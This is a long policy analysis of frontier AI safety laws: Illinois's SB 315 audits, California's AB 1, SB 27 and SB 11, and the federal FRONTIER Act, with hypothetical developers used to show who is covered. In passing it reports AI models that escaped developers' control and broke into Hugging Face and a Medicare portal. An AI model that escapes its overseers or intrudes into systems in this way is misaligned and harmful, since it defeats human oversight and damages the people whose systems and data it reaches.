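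Alder chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that hires such experts might qualify. Alder must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

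Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also give the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, though Alder must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some full reports anyway, because they exempted any it holds from public records requests.

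Skipping an audit could cost Alder up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Alder would not be penalized just for receiving a critical report. But breaking its own framework is a separate violation, so the auditor's findings could help the attorney general sue.

Illinois and California both let developers follow a designated federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, but Illinois does so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's. Federal guidance that required only incident reports might therefore qualify in California but not in Illinois. Congress could still preempt the Illinois audits outright.

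### Why the audits survived

California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 even though the requirement would not have begun until 2030, so Illinois's delay to 2028 can't explain why it kept them. Sponsors in Illinois had also supported audits from early on. Before Representative Daniel Didech carried SB 315 in the House, he introduced a broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which covered both large chatbot providers and frontier developers and required audits of the frontier developers. SB 315 kept the audits but left out the chatbot providers.

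Illinois probably benefited from acting after California and New York. By 2026 the biggest developers were already publishing frameworks for California, and New York had adopted most of the same text. Illinois's sponsors could treat those duties as settled and focus on adding one more, an outside check on whether companies follow their frameworks. This addition was also hard to oppose, because a company that follows its framework has little reason to fear a check, apart from the cost and the risk to its secrets.

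Speed may also have mattered. The bill had been dormant for a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four floor amendments on May 11. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Opponents had much less time than in New York, where the governor took six months to decide on the RAISE Act.

Republican leaders in both chambers also co-sponsored the bill, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the audits without criticizing them. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that supporters said the bill filled a gap left by slow federal action and spared ordinary chatbots and office tools. The second argument depends on the bill's narrow scope, since it assures most businesses that they will never face the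 audits.

The other difference was the governor's response. Newsom had vetoed one frontier bill and Hochul had rewritten another, but Pritzker signed SB 315. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes him calling Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails". The votes took place weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so it played no part in them.

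### The three laws compared

The three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same list of catastrophic harms. All three also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the laws provision by provision, and most of the differences concern checking and enforcement.

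| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State publishes a list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
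| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can a federal incident-reporting rule stand in for the state's? | Yes | Yes | Only if it also requires audits |

AEI's October report calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois audits are compatible with that view because developers can still write their own safety rules and need only provide evidence that they follow them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from transparency to verification.

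### Are they a national standard?

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. KPMG raises the same idea as a question. Dunne adds that Congress is considering a bill modeled on the states' laws, which would make the standard federal law.

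The claim is largely right for published documents, since people in Ohio can read Alder's framework online as easily as people in Chicago. The Illinois audit has an even wider effect because Illinois copied most of California's framework rules. An auditor who checks Alder's compliance in Illinois will also check most of what California requires, so the Illinois rule alone is enough to produce a public report on the whole company.

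The claim is weaker for anything that depends on a government. If Alder breaks its framework, the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois can seek penalties under these laws, but Ohio's cannot. If one of Alder's models causes a disaster in Cleveland, Alder must report it to those three states. Ohio has no right to a report, except that Alder must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

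The same laws also look like a patchwork to the companies, and Levi and colleagues, who advise such companies, use that word. If Alder reports on internal risks every quarter, it will file twelve summaries a year with three agencies, and most of the content will be repeated. That is a nuisance but hardly a barrier for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The three laws amount to a national standard of disclosure for a few developers, but not a national standard of safety, and any of the three states can change its part.

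### California's AB 1

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the first day of the new session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. Committees can still rewrite all of the bills, and the session's main work begins on January 4, 2027.

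Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had questioned Cal OES about the Hugging Face attack in August, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to amend SB 53. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report. AB 1 would widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents and cut the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. If AB 1 had been in force and covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had found the breach on August 15, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by August 16.

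The bill would also change which developers are covered. It would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by the blogger who had backed SB 1047 as thezvi. The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue.

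This would close the gap that lets Birch avoid SB 53. Birch has only $80 million in revenue, but if it spent $200 million on a training run in one year, it would have to meet the full set of duties. Cedar, whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations, would come under the law for the first time. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, training that model cost about $50 million, so Cedar would count as large only if the rest of its frontier research brought its spending for the year above $100 million.

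*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes AB 1 as covering more companies than SB 53. The group would still be small, because the cheapest run above the new threshold would cost about $10 million at the same price. AB 1 would still impose no duties on a landlord who uses AI to screen tenants.

The bill would have the state supervise large developers in many areas where SB 53 trusts them. The state would assign outside evaluators to work inside the company, whereas Illinois lets a developer pick its own auditor. Every frontier developer would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

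### SB 27 and SB 11

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of research. It targets the five fastest-moving developers, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Each developer would publish a monthly report on how it divides its computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the figures.

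The bill would then cap the share of computing that a developer may devote to recursive self-improvement, and Cal OES would adjust the cap every quarter. If Alder owned 100,000 chips and the cap were 20 percent, it could use 20,000 of them to have AI systems improve AI systems. With another 100,000 chips, it could use 40,000. The cap therefore slows this research relative to a company's other work, but the research can still grow as the company adds chips.

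Mowshowitz lists other provisions that could do more: minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research, and possibly direct limits on how fast capabilities may advance. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, says it could "seriously slow down capabilities progress" and that this is its purpose.

SB 11 is blunter. It would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary.

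| | Who would owe the main duties | Who checks the developer | What the state could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No outsider required | No model or research |
| Illinois's SB 315 (enacted) | The same | An auditor the developer hires | Operating without a filed disclosure |
| AB 1 (proposed) | Above 10^25 operations and $100 million a year in frontier research | Evaluators the state assigns | Activity that an emergency order covers |
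| SB 27 (proposed) | About five developers | Independent verifiers of monthly reports | Computing for self-improvement above a cap |

Between 2024 and 2026, frontier laws that covered few companies usually imposed light duties, because SB 1047 had failed and lighter bills had passed. These proposals also cover few companies but would impose heavier duties. SB 27 has the narrowest scope in the table and would interfere most with what the companies it covers do.

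The new bills have more powerful supporters than SB 1047 had. Attorney General Bonta's department is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, and the Assembly speaker is a co-author of AB 1. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta has also sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face. Newsom and Governor-elect Becerra both favor new rules, but that doesn't commit either of them to accepting a cap on research.

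### Objections and replies

A law that limits self-improvement has to define it. A month before the bills appeared, Lorica (2026) asked in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. SB 27 requires a developer to sort its computing into categories, but this doesn't settle the question. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable. Alder would have an incentive to call it safety research, and the verifiers would need enough expertise to challenge that classification.

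Lowering the compute threshold could also burden relatively harmless models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned in August that too broad a definition would do this. Bauer-Kahan's answer is the two-tier design, which reserves the strongest duties for companies that can afford them. This protects small companies better than it protects harmless models, because a rich company's harmless model would still come under the full rules if it passed 10^25 operations.

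Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters just as much as regulating frontier AI, and that frontier developers cannot manage that risk alone. She is right about hospitals and banks, which know their patients and customers. But research inside a developer's data center is not part of any other industry, so no sector regulator is in a position to oversee it.

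Advocates of preemption object to any state action. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (2026), Londono calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a federal law that overrides the states. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), compares state AI rules to the tolls that slowed medieval shipping on the Rhine. The comparison suits the fees that New York and Illinois charge but fits their disclosure rules poorly, because a ship paid again at each toll, while Alder can publish the same framework for every state.

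Research caps would give the advocates a better case. If California allowed 20 percent of computing for self-improvement and New York allowed 10 percent, Alder could not run a single research program at both limits and would probably follow New York's everywhere. A cap would also apply to experiments in Texas on models that Alder never sells, so SB 27 would be much more vulnerable than SB 53 to the challenge that *Ross* left open against state laws on out-of-state conduct.

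The sponsors reply that nobody else is acting. Becker says AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside him, argues that competition keeps companies from adopting even basic precautions because none will risk falling behind. A rule that binds all the leading developers is a reasonable response to that problem, provided it does not result in a developer outside the state's reach taking the lead.

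Mowshowitz expects critics to say that the bills favor the big developers, but he argues that they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. He is right about the caps, which would leave smaller rivals free to catch up. Some of the developers' staff welcome the bills anyway. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will too. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, likes AB 1 but worries about capping computing by share. These employees are speaking for themselves, and their companies may still lobby for changes.

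Companies that dislike the bills could also ask Congress to preempt them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that many new members want strict AI rules, but that President Trump prefers light ones and can veto any bill. A federal law that displaced California's would therefore probably require less of developers than AB 1 does, at least while he is in office.

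## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act: from federal ceiling to federal floor

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, large AI developers would take on federal duties much like those in SB 53, and in exchange states would be barred for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The sponsors narrowed the ban on state laws in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep rules stricter than the federal ones.

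Obernolte had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two more members from each party joined the release of the 269-page text.

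### The June draft

The draft used the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but added a revenue test for every developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. Birch, the invented company with $80 million in revenue, would have had a few duties, as it does in California. A company that does large training runs but sells nothing would have had no duties. The main duties would have fallen on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

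Alder would have had much the same duties as under SB 53, including a public safety framework and incident reports within 15 days. It would also have had to hire an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private auditor, to examine its precautions every six months. CAISI would have run the system. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million.

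Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks these duties would achieve more than the state laws they were copied from. His example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, but the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards by regulation. He also expects Illinois's auditors to compete for clients by being easy to deal with, since the developers choose and pay them. A federal regulator could refuse a license to an auditor that did this.

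He found two weaknesses. The draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. It was also unclear whether Alder would have to improve its precautions if a verifier judged them inadequate.

### Where development ends and use begins

The draft barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does to a model before deployment, such as choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws and regulate what happens after deployment.

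Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The office said it would also "preempt" California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, which makes large AI companies mark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would override state law in both cases, but it would replace only the frontier laws with similar binding federal duties.

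Chatbot laws show why the line is hard to draw. If a state requires chatbots to show a suicide hotline number to anyone who mentions self-harm, the operator can add a separate program that detects such messages and displays the number. This changes the product but not the model. If the state instead forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, a filter will catch some bad answers, but the operator may find that only retraining the model, which is development, works reliably.

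DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) expected laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive. Bullock was less sure, because companies might be able to obey some laws addressed to operators only by changing how they train a model. He gave Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act as an example.

His doubt rests on how courts have read similar clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from animals unable to walk, and defended the ban as a rule about sales. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A court could likewise judge a chatbot law by what it makes developers do rather than by its wording.

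Bullock also thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Texas's HB 149 and Colorado's SB 26-189. The Texas law is the clearer case because it forbids developing AI for certain purposes, including the production of child sexual abuse material. Colorado's law puts many of its duties on businesses that use AI, so a court could plausibly have struck down the rules for software vendors but still required employers to explain why they rejected applicants.

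### Why the June draft met resistance

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

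Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. He said in a story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That was a fair test, and the draft failed it because its new duties dealt mainly with catastrophic risk, while its ban on state laws could reach child safety and training data.

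Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but concluded that it would do more harm than good. He worried most about laws that states had not yet written. As models become more capable, states will probably want rules between 2027 and 2029 that would have seemed extreme in 2026, and the draft would have blocked them. But he asked the Democrats who dismissed the draft what better bill they had.

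### The July bill

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, the week the Hugging Face attack became news. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the attack as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The table compares the June draft with the July bill, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

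| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | Above 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
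| Outside checks | A licensed verifier for large developers, every six months | A yearly audit for large developers; also a licensed verifier for very large ones, at least every six months |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same; $10 million per day for violating an emergency order |
| Office in charge | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
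| State laws it overrides | Those "specifically regulating the development" of a model | Those that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas |
| End of the override | After three years | No end date |

Birch has spent $200 million on its one big training run, so it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to produce a report with each new model and report incidents. Unlike California, the federal government could fine it for failing to do so. Cedar would still have no obligations. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so Cedar would come under the act only if it trained a bigger model.

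Alder would count as very large if it had spent $10 billion on AI in three years. Its yearly auditor would check whether it follows its own framework, much as an Illinois auditor does. Its verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which the Illinois auditor does not do. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard could allow large risks. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is $50 million, so the model would easily pass if its expected benefits were $10 billion, even if Alder and its customers received the benefits and strangers bore the loss. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill leaves the first decision about a risky release to a company with a strong incentive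 to go ahead. The verifier can recommend changes but can't stop the release.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No federal official could restrict a model on that ground in any other way, so the department could not use export controls for this, as it arguably did against Anthropic in June.

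Anthropic would have gained written reasons and a right to a hearing, but little help from the courts. Courts could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order, but they could not otherwise review it until the Secretary had issued a final one. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June restrictions did, would have ended before a judge could consider any other challenge.

The bill also treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define loss of control, but the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach would probably have qualified. Any state's attorney general could opt in to receive such reports and to sue for violations of the reporting rules. That would give Ohio's attorney general a role that the three state laws do not.

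### What the narrower preemption would still block

The July bill sorts state laws by subject. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill expressly preserves state laws protecting minors, general laws, most rules for businesses that use AI, and states' rules for their own AI systems.

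This change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because it would have barred states from passing even light transparency rules. It endorsed the July bill as "the best proposal (so far)", according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. He had argued that replacing state rules with federal rules on the same subjects would be a reasonable compromise, and the July bill came much closer to that.

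Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that preemption would begin at once while the federal duties would take effect in stages. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would immediately lose its power to enforce safety frameworks, but federal law would not require large developers to have them until March 1, 2028. The first verifier might be licensed around that time, and if so, Alder would have until 2029 to hire one. AVERI, which supports the bill, also wants the state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready.

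The text also partly supports the group's complaint about loose drafting. The clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not clearly limit them to catastrophes. It could therefore override a state rule requiring developers to report injuries to hospital patients, even though the federal bill has no equivalent requirement.

Preemption would also shield more companies from state rules than the federal duties would apply to. The ban on state rules covers anyone who builds an AI model, whatever its size. California's AB 1 would require Cedar to assess its models for catastrophic risk and report on incidents. Under the July bill, California could not require those reports, and Cedar would not have to submit them to the federal government either.

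But the three areas all concern information and outside checks. The clause does not mention bans on releasing a model or caps on research, so under its wording California might lose SB 53's safety frameworks but keep SB 27's limit on computing for self-improvement. The sponsors can hardly have intended to displace the lighter rules and leave the heaviest one in place. Developers would surely argue that the cap conflicts with the federal system, and they might win.

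### The November revisions and four state rules

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of revisions that would turn the clause into "floor preemption". This would let state laws more protective than the federal act survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by November 29.

The revisions would also add corrective orders. Under the July bill, a verifier recommends corrective actions, and Alder must say within 14 days what it has done or plans to do about them. The bill does not clearly require Alder to take those actions except in an emergency.

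Suppose Birch's revenue grows to $600 million, but it has spent only $400 million on AI in three years. SB 53 would treat it as a large developer and require a safety framework, while the July bill would not. A federal ceiling would exempt Birch from that requirement, but a floor would protect its neighbors in California because the state could keep requiring the framework.

The table follows four state rules through the three versions. The November column assumes that the final text matches the summary.

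| Could the state still enforce it? | June draft | July bill | November revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's safety frameworks | No, for three years | No | Yes, where more protective |
| Illinois's yearly audit | No, for three years | No | Yes, where more protective |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | No, for three years | Probably, because it isn't about catastrophic risk | Probably |
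| A chatbot safety law like Idaho's | Uncertain, if compliance requires retraining | Yes, as far as it protects minors | Yes, on the same terms |

Whether a state law is "more protective" can be hard to judge. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the July bill's, but SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and the July bill has no whistleblower rules. California would keep its stronger provisions if courts compare the laws provision by provision, but if they compare whole laws, the weaker deadline could count against the rest of SB 53. The Illinois audit would be easier to keep but would add little, because the July bill requires a nearly identical yearly audit.

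### What industry and the White House want

Technology companies have less reason to like this version. Preemption benefits them mainly by relieving them of state rules, but a floor adds federal rules while leaving stricter state ones in place. Even in July, when the bill still had a ceiling, Trahan's office did not quote CCIA among the bill's supporters.

CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It is also a poor argument for preempting frontier laws, which put no duties on a bank or factory that adopts AI.

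Other groups on the right were friendlier to the July bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving the rest of the industry alone. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, gave the same reason for sponsoring it. The narrow scope thus helped the federal bill win Republican support, much as it had helped in Illinois.

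In March, the White House had asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and to rely on existing agencies. The June draft came close to barring state regulation but gave CAISI much of the role of a regulator. The November version would move further from the White House's request on both points, because states would keep their stricter rules and the Commerce Department would have more power over developers.

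### Rival bills

On the day Trahan released her revisions, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a broad measure with support from both parties. Maloy is a Republican, and her state's own frontier bill failed after the White House opposed it. It will remain unclear which state laws the act would leave in place until the sponsors publish statutory language. Beyer had already joined Trahan in September to urge House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

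Some Democrats have proposed other approaches. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework for catastrophic risks, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, but a developer can favor regulation and still prefer a light federal version.

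Republicans have several alternatives. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a Senate plan from March that combined preemption with an Energy Department program to study loss of control over AI and its use as a weapon. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the moratorium, has proposed a national framework called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley's much narrower AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even when no law has been broken. Bullock found that the June draft lacked this protection.

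### What a Democratic Congress can and cannot do

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* last listed the FRONTIER Act as in committee. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democratic leaders will then decide which bills reach the floor, and Democratic chairs will decide what the committees consider. They can call developers and officials to testify, and they can block votes on a ceiling or a moratorium. They can also refuse to put preemption into a spending or defense bill, the route Republicans tried twice in 2025.

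Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers: 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With bare majorities of 218 representatives and 51 senators, Democrats would need 72 House Republicans and 16 Senate Republicans to override President Trump. Before the election, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise, and the election has strengthened that argument.

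The president's veto also protects powers he already uses. Congress could not make him follow the FRONTIER Act's procedure before restricting a model unless he signed the bill or two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. It also could not easily stop the Justice Department from suing states.

If the two sides fail to agree on a federal law, the state laws remain in force, and California can add AB 1 to them. Democrats who favor those laws are therefore under less pressure to make a deal than the other side, at least on preemption. But they need a federal law for things no state can provide, such as federal licensing of auditors and a lawful national procedure for stopping a dangerous model. To get those from this president, they would probably have to give up some of the floor.

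## How well model size tracks danger

All three state frontier laws, like SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act, are based on the premise that the compute used to train a model is a usable sign of how dangerous it may be. Compute is still a reasonable way to predict which companies will reach a new ability first, but it is much less reliable for predicting which models will have that ability a year later.

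### The case for counting operations

A developer has to reserve chips for a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations the run will take. A law based on compute can therefore impose duties before the model exists, while a law based on what a model can do can apply only once there is something to test.

Compute also rises with general ability. Epoch AI calls compute "a useful proxy" for what models can do, and often uses this link to estimate a model's compute from its test scores when the developer hasn't disclosed it. For models whose compute is public, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

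A training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, so no company crosses that limit by accident, and a startup can tell that it is exempt without paying anyone to check. If a law instead covered every model with dangerous abilities, each startup would have to test its models for those abilities to find out whether the law applied.

Events in 2026 partly support the premise that danger tracks model size. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing, which came in April from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were also OpenAI's. New dangers have so far tended to appear first at the companies that spend the most, but a company's most capable model is not always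 its largest. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5.

### How many models are over the limit?

In its May 2026 count, which used Epoch's data, CSIS found three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three date from the first seven months of 2025, so the count provides little information about the models people use now.

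Even for 2025, the estimates conflict. Another of Epoch's lists puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the limit, and Claude Opus 4, which CSIS does not name, at 1.5 × 10^26. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is off by the average factor of 2.2, the true figure could be as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model is above the limit.

The leading developers no longer disclose their training compute. In a table of model scores from Epoch AI, the compute column is blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. SB 53 doesn't require developers to include the figure in their transparency reports.

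The true number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is almost certainly above three in December 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, about 1 percent of that spending would pay for a training run at the limit. In May 2025, Epoch forecast ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

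### Better methods need less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. Some of the gain comes from better algorithms, but much of it probably comes from better training data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year. He gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

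The time until an ability that now takes 10^26 operations takes only 10^25 follows from the yearly gain:

years = 1 ÷ log10(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 3 years and 4 months |
| 10× (his best guess) | 1 year |
| 50× (high end) | 7 months |

Ho's best guess is that matching the ability of a model that puts its developer under SB 53 today will take a tenth as much computing in December 2027 and a hundredth as much a year later. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, that computing would cost $10 million and then $1 million, even if chips get no cheaper.

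Cedar, the invented company with no duties under SB 53, used 5 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model, a quarter of what Alder used. With a tenfold yearly gain, Cedar could match Alder's present model in about seven months with another run of 5 × 10^25 operations, and it would still have no duties under the law.

Epoch's table of scores contains a real case of this kind.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Score on Epoch's index |
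|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Only Grok 4 is above the compute limit. Kimi K2.5 matched its score about six months later with roughly 1/86 of the compute. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4, but if Epoch's compute figure for it is right, OpenAI would not have owed a transparency report for it even if SB 53 had been in force when it was released in August 2025.

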